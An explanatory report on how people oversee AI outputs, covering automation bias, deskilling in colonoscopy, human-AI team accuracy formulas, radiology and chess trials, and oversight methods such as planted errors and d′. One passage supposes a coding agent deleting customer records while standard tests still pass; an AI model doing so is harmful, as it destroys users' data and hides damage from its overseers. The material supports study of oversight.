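The experiment can't show that West Point's training caused the difference. Cadets knew more about AI than the public, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common. The cadets were also all at an American academy and mostly men, while the public came from nine countries and were mostly women. Only 45% of invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit.

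Both groups took a survey in which a mistake harmed nobody. The cadets' results are encouraging about wrong labels on a screen, but the experiment didn't test missed alerts, such as targets the software never marked, because people could revise an answer only after receiving explicit advice.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop making an effort. He starts with a mathematical model of a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good. A machine gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and *a* measures how precise the machine is. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that this one is good is

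$$P(\text{good} \mid s) = \frac{s^{a-1}}{s^{a-1} + (1-s)^{a-1}}.$$

For a score of 0.8, this gives 50% when *a* = 1 (a useless machine), 80% when *a* = 2 and 98.5% when *a* = 4. The recruiter can also examine the candidate closely, which always reveals the truth but takes effort *C*. This is worthwhile only if the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds *C*. If *C* is 0.1, the recruiter checks a candidate with a score of 0.8 when *a* = 2 and trusts the machine when *a* = 4.

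The table applies the model with *C* = 0.1.

| Precision *a* | Machine's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 94% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Raising the machine's accuracy from 75% to 87.5% halves the number of checks and increases the number of wrong decisions. With a nearly perfect machine, the errors almost disappear again. The danger is therefore greatest in between, when the machine is accurate enough that people check it less but still makes mistakes. The recruiter in this model is acting rationally, because the saved effort matters more to them than the extra errors.

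Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from test results collected by the OECD. Some recruiters had no AI, while the others had one that was perfect, good (85% accurate) or weaker (75%), and knew which kind they had.

Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically, while recruiters with the weaker AI improved over time. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

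However, the difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters made the right interview decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The weaker AI had a clearer advantage on a measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but this result was only just statistically significant. Collins doubts that it would replicate, although he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

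He also points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in more than their accuracy. Recruiters were told that one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some". Perhaps this wording made recruiters relax. If so, a more cautious description of the good AI might have kept them alert.

Recruiters also rejected sound advice. Anyone who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time. The recruiters who used it were right 74.4% of the time, so they must have turned a right recommendation into a wrong decision for at least one résumé in ten. With the perfect AI, recruiters could only go wrong by overriding it, yet experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones. The model doesn't account for this, because in it a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. In the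 experiment, recruiters could be careless about some of the AI's errors and overconfident about their own corrections.

### When people lose the skill to check

Automation can also weaken the skills that people need to correct it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers can't automate. Designers also expect a person to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the most difficult situations.

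Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may be out of practice when they have to step in. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective attention on a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

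Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with it than either the person or the system could alone. Loss of skill threatens even the first goal, because people can't take over a job they no longer know how to do.

A study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, suggests that this could happen to experienced specialists within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the video, much as Maven draws boxes around vehicles. After its introduction, doctors used it in only some examinations.

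The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences, including patients' age and sex.

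The study was observational, though, and other things changed over those months. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also lower than the 28.4% from before they had the software. Since such software usually helps doctors find more, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

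Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have formed a habit rather than lost skill. They may have become used to waiting for a box to appear and searched the rest of the screen less actively. They might be able to drop that habit after a few weeks without the software, whereas lost skill would probably take longer to rebuild. The study followed them for only three months after the AI arrived, so it can't show whether the decline lasted.

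Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had learned to find adenomas unaided. Bainbridge noticed that the operators of her time could likewise supervise automated plants because they had once run them by hand. She warned that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Trainees who have always had boxes on the screen may never learn to find adenomas unaided, a skill the Polish doctors may have begun to lose.

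## When a person and a machine do better together than alone

The promise of augmented intelligence is that a person and a machine will decide better together than either would alone. A reviewer who misses some of the machine's errors can still improve the results, but one who also overrules its correct answers may make them worse. For yes-or-no cases, a short formula gives the point at which wrongly overruling the machine does more harm than correcting its errors does good.

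### The accuracy of a reviewed machine

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *o* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. Correct outputs that survive the review make up *a*(1 − *o*) of all cases. Errors make up 1 − *a*, and the reviewer turns a share *c* of them into correct answers, since the opposite of a wrong yes is a right no. Accuracy after review is therefore

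$$a(1-o) + (1-a)c.$$

Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, accuracy rises from 90% to 92.2% (88.2% + 4.0%). At 5%, accuracy falls to 89.5% (85.5% + 4.0%), and the organisation would have done slightly better without the review.

If the same reviewer checks a machine that is right 99% of the time, with *c* still at 40% and *o* at 2%, the review lowers accuracy from 0.99 to 0.974. The reviewer is no worse at the job, but there are only ten errors to find in 1,000 cases. The reviewer fixes four of them and spoils about 20 correct answers.

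Review improves accuracy only if

$$o < \frac{(1-a)c}{a}.$$

If the machine is 90% accurate, this reviewer can wrongly override about one in 22 of its correct outputs before the review does more harm than good. If the machine is 99% accurate, the limit is about one in 250, so the reviewer must be more selective about overriding it.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. With the 99% machine, the review is still worthwhile if the four errors it fixes are, on average, more than five times as serious as the 20 it introduces. That could easily be true in targeting, where a caught error might be a strike on a school and a wrong override might spare a truck that someone can find again the next day. It is less likely in health insurance, where wrongly overturning an approval may delay a patient's treatment.

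### What experiments find on average

Researchers distinguish human augmentation, in which a team does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which it does better than either the person or the machine alone. Many studies measure only augmentation. The customer-support study, for instance, compared agents who had the AI assistant with agents who didn't, so it can't show how well the assistant would have done by itself.

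Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested for both. They gathered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, teams did better than people alone (*g* = +0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

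| Experiments | Team compared with the better of person and machine (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person was better alone | +0.46 |
| Machine was better alone | −0.54 |

The result for creating content is based on only 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work the machine can fill in the routine parts while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance. Checking targets and reviewing insurance claims are both decisions, so the less favourable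 figure applies to them.

Whether the person or the machine was better alone made an even larger difference. In one experiment in the collection, each task used people from the same pool, the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and the team reached 69%, less than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone reached 81% and the team reached 90%, more than either alone.

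The formula implies that if people caught 40% of the AI's errors on hotel reviews, they also wrongly changed about a fifth of its correct answers. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, even if they left all its correct answers alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, which would explain both results.

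Comparing a team with the better of the person and the machine is slightly unfair to the team. Researchers know which one did better only after the experiment, and the better score probably includes some luck, whereas an organisation would have to choose between them beforehand. This bias probably explains only part of the −0.54 in cases where the machine was better, because luck matters less when one side is clearly ahead.

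Most of these experiments tested older predictive systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) analyzed 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = +0.53), but teams again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only the 171 effect sizes for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. Its confidence interval overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so it doesn't show that teams have become worse, but they still fall short with generative AI.

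The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This fits the explanation for creative tasks, but the comparison is exploratory and those experiments may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many probably tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. It leaves out systems that aren't generative, such as Maven's vehicle detectors, so the 2024 results are still a closer match for those.

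### Two tests in radiology

Swedish breast screening shows that dividing work between radiologists and AI can work well. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

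Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. The detection rates in the first row below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

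| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This is strong evidence that AI can replace much of the second reader's work without making screening worse. The evidence that it prevents interval cancers is weaker. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88, but the confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

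The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers don't fall. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were interval cancers, which gives a sensitivity of 80.5%. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers found years early, and others may never have harmed the patient. The European panel leans towards a real benefit, since most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

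MASAI had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show synergy, only that one arrangement of people with AI did at least as well as one arrangement of people without it. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of the marks on the images. Because the score determined how many people read each mammogram, a low score for a real cancer removed a reader from a case that needed one. When researchers later ran the version used in MASAI on past mammograms, it gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight would have gone to a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%.

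Radiologists did worse when they had to combine the machine's estimates with their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimated probability of each disease, or both. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

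The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates closed about 18% of the usual gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The AI's estimates improved accuracy when it was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history improved the diagnoses, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The researchers calculated that someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

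Agarwal and colleagues describe the failure with a model of how people update their beliefs. In simplified form,

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b\,\log(\text{weight of the AI's evidence}) + d\,\log(\text{own odds}).$$

Someone who correctly combines the AI's evidence with their own has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they have already seen. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, with *b* smaller than *d*. This mistake alone could not have made their decisions worse, only limited the benefit, because they would still have adjusted their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. The harm came from treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

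For example, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a radiologist sees a shadow on the image and puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favor. The AI gives the same odds based on the same shadow. A radiologist who treats these as separate pieces of evidence multiplies them to get 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the AI has detected nothing the radiologist missed, the correct odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%.

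Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Far more cases would go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists could learn to combine the evidence properly. The data are fairly old. The experiment's registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), gives dates from January to May 2022, and the AI is an academic model from 2019. The radiologists also had only a short introduction to the AI, with 50 example patients, and months of practice might have taught them more.

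The two studies are compatible because MASAI compared AI and its readers with two radiologists, while the X-ray experiment compared a radiologist with and without AI. The difference in design also matters. In MASAI, the software determined how much human attention each image received, so the radiologists didn't have to decide each time how much weight to give a probability.

### What people still add in chess

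The best-known success of human-machine teaming came from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which he and his opponent could both consult a computer. Open "freestyle" tournaments followed, and in 2005 two American amateurs who were good with chess software won one of them, ahead of grandmasters. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that mixed teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best people and the best machines in the events of 2005 to 2008. Players reported finding positions that they judged better than their program did, even though the program was stronger overall.

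The idea soon reached the Pentagon. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) recounts that Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary behind the Third Offset Strategy, argued for "centaur" weapons that would need human control. But chess programs kept improving. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) reports that Kasparov noticed the human partner, who had once set the strategy, was increasingly doing "quality control" on the computer's moves. In a freestyle tournament in 2017, a computer engine finished first and the best centaur came third.

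Strong players still compete with computer help mainly in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and may use any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses. One of his wins came after an opponent's clerical error. Players drew 119 of the 136 games. Edwards had won a tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses.

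Edwards gives examples of what a person could contribute until recently. In a 2017 game he prepared a sacrifice that programs rated poorly at first because it seemed to lose a piece. They confirmed it only after a deeper search. In the championship final he tried to outmanoeuvre an opponent behind fixed pawns, a plan too long for the programs to calculate. He had to give it up because it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. Edwards thinks such long plans may be the main hope left for human players.

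The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because every player in the final was a person using an engine. They show that the players were evenly matched, and two flawless opponents would draw every game. A proper test would set a person with an engine against the same engine alone, with the same computer and time. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped 84 lines of chess research from 2023 to 2026 and found that collaboration between people and AI was among the less studied subjects. They also warn that better play by people with AI doesn't establish synergy.

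In simulations, Shoresh paired Leela, a strong chess engine, with Maia, a program trained to play like a person. He found that the pair had a high potential to play better together than either would alone, if something chose well between their moves. A neural network he trained to make this choice did better than a chess expert. So human-like moves may still be useful, but a person may not be the best judge of when to play them.

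### When average accuracy is the wrong test

Chess has fixed rules, so a program that was strong last month will be strong today. Conditions in war and medicine change, and in war an enemy will also try to make the machine fail. In the formula, *a* is an average over past cases, so it may not hold once an enemy discovers which camouflage fools a detector and uses it as often as possible.

Take the 99% machine and the reviewer who lowered its accuracy to 97.4%. Suppose its accuracy drops to 50% on vehicles under a new kind of net, while the reviewer still catches 40% of its errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs. For those vehicles, accuracy with the review is

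$$0.50 \times 0.98 + 0.50 \times 0.40 = 0.69.$$

The review adds 19 percentage points on the new cases and subtracts about 1.6 on the ordinary ones. The gains and losses balance if about one vehicle in 13 is under the new net. The review can also be worthwhile at a lower rate if the reviewer's corrections reveal the problem early, as when soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that bad weather was causing their algorithm to make mistakes.

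This defence of human review depends on the person seeing something the machine doesn't. A decoy that fools a camera may also fool an analyst who looks through the same camera, in which case *c* might be close to zero.

Ryseff, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024) that people do have such an advantage. His example is software that can find a battalion of enemy vehicles but doesn't understand why their commander put them there. He adds that no data set will ever fully capture the knowledge that people bring to war. That prediction looks less safe than it did in 2024, since language models in Maven already help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. His argument is stronger as a description of what a particular machine lacks today.

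Ryseff also argues that developers should train a machine to do what people can't, even if it scores worse on its own. Suppose people find 60 of 100 hidden bombs. A model that finds 70, of which people would have found 58, raises the total from 60 to 72. Another model finds only 20, but people would have missed all of them, so the total with that model is 80.

Responsibility is a reason to involve a person even if that person doesn't improve the results. A patient or a bereaved family can demand an explanation from a person, and a court can hold that person to account, as the law may require. Accountability doesn't necessarily require someone to review every case. A commander could answer for choosing the machine, its threshold and its operating conditions. Signing a file without reading it, as happened at Cigna, provides much less accountability.

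With the 99% machine, keeping the reviewer adds about 16 errors in every 1,000 ordinary cases. An army or an insurer may reasonably accept those errors for accountability or protection against surprises, but to make that decision it needs to test the machine both alone and with its reviewers. Where law or ethics rules out letting the machine act alone, the useful comparison is between a person with the machine and a person without it, and the machine's help usually improves the result.

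## Ways to keep human review effective

An organisation can tell whether reviewers improve or worsen a machine's results only if it knows what share of the wrong outputs and what share of the correct ones they reject. It can't measure these shares in ordinary work, because nobody knows for certain which outputs were wrong. Airports deal with a similar problem by planting errors deliberately.

### Planted cases

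Weapons are so rare in hand luggage that security officers screening X-rays get little practice at finding them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the officer catches it, and officers receive regular feedback. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum score to take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats.

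The method depends on the planted images looking real, because officers who learn to spot fakes can score well without getting any better at finding weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images, and the officers judged about a third of them unrealistic in some way. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

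An army could test reviewers by planting an error among their real cases, such as a tractor labelled as a rocket launcher. An insurer could plant a refusal that the patient's file contradicts. The most realistic tests would be past errors by the software that someone later discovered. The software would have to withdraw each planted error as soon as the reviewer responded, before a unit could fire at the tractor or a patient could receive the refusal letter.

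The planted errors should include things the machine failed to flag, such as a launcher with no box around it. Omissions are hard to spot even for software. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71. Seven errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake.

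### Measuring vigilance with d′

Judging a reviewer requires both the catch rate and the rate of false alarms, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates.

Suppose each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, so wherever the reviewer draws the line, some errors get through and some sound outputs don't. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The formula is

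$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where *H* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects, *F* is the share of sound outputs the reviewer rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors and wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer rejects sound and wrong outputs equally often.

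The same reviewer could catch 80% of the errors just by becoming more suspicious, but would then reject about 24% of the sound outputs. d′ would stay at 1.53, and only the threshold for rejecting an output would change. An intervention that makes people reject more advice may therefore not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

The override rate, which is much easier to collect, can't make this distinction. The reviewers in the table are invented.

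| Reviewer | Machine's error rate | Wrong outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly attentive | 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% | 1.53 |
| Rejecting at random | 10% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Very attentive, with a good machine | 1% | 90% | 2% | 2.9% | 3.34 |
| Inattentive, with a worse machine | 10% | 12% | 2% | 3.0% | 0.88 |

The override rate alone doesn't show whether human review is effective. A rate of 15% can come from useful corrections or from noise, and a rate of about 3% can mean that there is little to correct or that the reviewer misses nearly nine errors in ten.

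Measuring d′ takes time. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a day, with one planted error in every 50, needs about 12 working days to see 50 plants. A catch rate of 60% would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the figures are more reliable for a team than for one person. To measure how often the reviewer rejects sound outputs, the organisation also needs outputs it knows to be sound, or somebody to recheck the rejected ones. d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much among sound outputs as among faulty ones. This may not be true, so it is best to publish the catch rate and the false-alarm rate along with d′.

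It is hard to find figures on the share of known errors caught by people who review AI in armies or companies. The public accounts of Maven and of Cigna's PxDx system describe how many cases people handled and how fast, but don't give this share. The organisations may have internal figures.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people stop and think. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, the AI's advice and an explanation appeared at once. In the forcing versions, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the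 advice, or click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% in the forcing versions. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with the ordinary versions and 27% with the forcing versions, compared with 49% for people without any AI. The forcing versions therefore recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% with the ordinary designs and 57% with forcing. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to 67%. So part of the improvement on wrong advice seems to have come from people following the AI less in general. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than a forced wait. Participants also found the forcing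 versions more complex.

A reviewer's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, is still worth recording. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AI systems, compared people's first and final answers to calculate how far they relied on the advice. At West Point, this comparison could have separated cadets who rejected sound advice from those who had agreed with it all along. Answering first may also be the best protection against missed objects, because an analyst who searches the video before the AI's boxes appear has to look everywhere. However, reviewers then have to do the whole job themselves, which at Cigna would have meant doctors opening every file.

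### A second reviewer for disagreements

Once the person and the machine have answered separately, their disagreements show where a second person might help. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple rule for when to bring one in. If the first person and the AI agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie.

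Researchers tested the rule on more than 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which one person decides after seeing the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers combined answers that people had already given, so the study did not test the rule at work.

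However, the rule has a serious weakness for oversight. When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than the usual arrangement. This drop came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | One person with AI advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: final answer correct | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: final answer correct | 80% | 47% |

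People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. The second person was not attached to an earlier answer, but the cases that misled the AI often misled people too. The rule did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An army that mainly wants to avoid striking a school might do better to investigate disagreements, giving the second reviewer more time and different evidence instead of just a vote.

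Berger and colleagues also found that the result depended on the second person's ability. People in the weakest third gained 17 points compared with receiving AI advice when someone from the strongest third broke the ties, but lost about one point when the tiebreaker was as weak as they were. An organisation could therefore save its most experienced staff for disputed cases.

Adding a later reviewer who sees what a colleague has already accepted is a weaker safeguard. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recounts an American appeal in a case where a lawyer had submitted a filing that cited nonexistent court cases. The trial court relied on the invented cases in its order, which the appeal court later threw out. Both the lawyer and the judge could have looked the cases up, but the judge may have assumed that the lawyer had done so.

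### Confidence scores and explanations

Designers often show reviewers how sure the machine is. One version of the meal experiment did this whenever the AI was uncertain, and people did no better than with an explanation alone. A reviewer who sees a low percentage knows to be careful but not what to look for. A list of the model's known limits may be more useful. An analyst who knows that a detector often mistakes snow-covered tractors for launchers can check anything it labels a launcher for tracks or a gun barrel. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, though, because each new version of the model may fail in new ways.

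Explanations may not help reviewers see where a machine's reasoning goes wrong. Checking an explanation takes effort, and Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat its presence as a sign that the machine is competent, which raises trust whether or not the explanation is any good. Berger and colleagues reviewed 16 experimental conditions with explanations and found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with plain advice. Badly designed oversight also gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control, according to a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti that Gaube and colleagues cite.

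A newer experiment shows how a better-looking result can hide this problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Across the designs, for every extra percentage point of right advice that people accepted, they also accepted about 0.88 points more of the wrong advice. Because the AI was usually right, this would raise the team's accuracy by

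$$0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 0.88 = 0.53$$

percentage points. A manager who saw only the accuracy might credit the new screen with making people better reviewers, when they had mostly become more agreeable.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift among 290 people deciding whether a set of words contained a given theme. An AI recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they answered yes. It did not significantly change their d′, which here measured how well they detected themes, not how well they caught the AI's errors. People with more knowledge of the task shifted their threshold just as much. Those who could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation had a threshold close to that of people working alone. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a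 recommendation.

Better displays can save reviewers time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed what a task required and what an AI agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The time saved is useful if reviewers spend it on further checks, but they might skip these because they feel more confident.

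### Practice with errors and without the machine

Baggage screening offers the best precedent for training. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies which found that officers need both initial and regular follow-up training to stay good at detecting threats, and international rules require both. The equivalent for AI would be for reviewers to practise on a mix of the machine's known errors and sound outputs, then learn which were which.

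Benk and Miller's experiment gives this some support. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without, and their d′ was higher in the second set. It rose most among those who explored the evidence without a recommendation. But every group got feedback on the first ten puzzles, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to the feedback.

What reviewers practise probably matters more than how long they practise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed defects that produced no error message, yet felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. For example, rerunning the standard tests may not reveal that an agent has deleted customer records, but counting the records before and after would. Training in how to find particular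 faults becomes outdated as the machine changes, so someone has to keep collecting new errors for reviewers to practise on.

Reviewers may also need to practise without the machine to keep the skills to check it, but practice alone may not be enough. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the AI after it arrived, yet they found fewer growths in those examinations than they had before. If the AI caused the decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided work may help only if doctors get feedback on what they missed. Requiring reviewers to answer before they see the machine's output would build practice into every case, and the output would give them some feedback, though that feedback would not always be correct.

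When staff practice without the machine, some current cases don't get its help. A hospital can reduce the number of these cases by having staff practice on recorded examinations with known results, and an army can do the same with old video, but this takes staff away from current work.

### Limits on cases per hour

EU rules require baggage screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes, on the theory that attention fades. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a four-month field study at an international airport, compared 22 officers who screened for up to 60 minutes with 19 who kept to the 20-minute limit. The share of planted threats they caught stayed stable at low and average workloads, even in the longer sessions. When the workload was high, officers sped up and caught a smaller share.

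The study was small and covered one airport, but it suggests that an organisation should limit the rate of work before considering the length of a session. For AI review, this means limiting the number of cases per hour. If a proper check takes two minutes, a reviewer can do 30 an hour, so 600 cases an hour need 20 reviewers. With only ten, half the cases must wait, and the limit achieves nothing if the AI's decisions on those cases take effect by default.

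A minimum time per case is easier to enforce, since the software can keep the approval button inactive for two minutes. But a reviewer can still ignore the case during that time. Planted cases would show whether the extra time led to better checking.

### Roles and the authority to refuse

A reviewer who spots an error must also be able to act on it. In a framework that 20 researchers developed after a seminar in 2025, Gaube and colleagues write that an organisation must give reviewers the information, competence and authority they need for meaningful oversight. They add that reviewers need a fair chance of noticing the relevant information and must be willing to intervene, and that intervening must be practical at that moment.

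The framework also divides the work among several roles. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a committee can stop the hospital from using the AI for a whole group of patients. The radiologist therefore doesn't have to find patterns, which one person can't do from single cases. A reviewer who sees two strange errors in a month may dismiss them, but someone who sees the same two from each of 50 reviewers has 100 errors to investigate.

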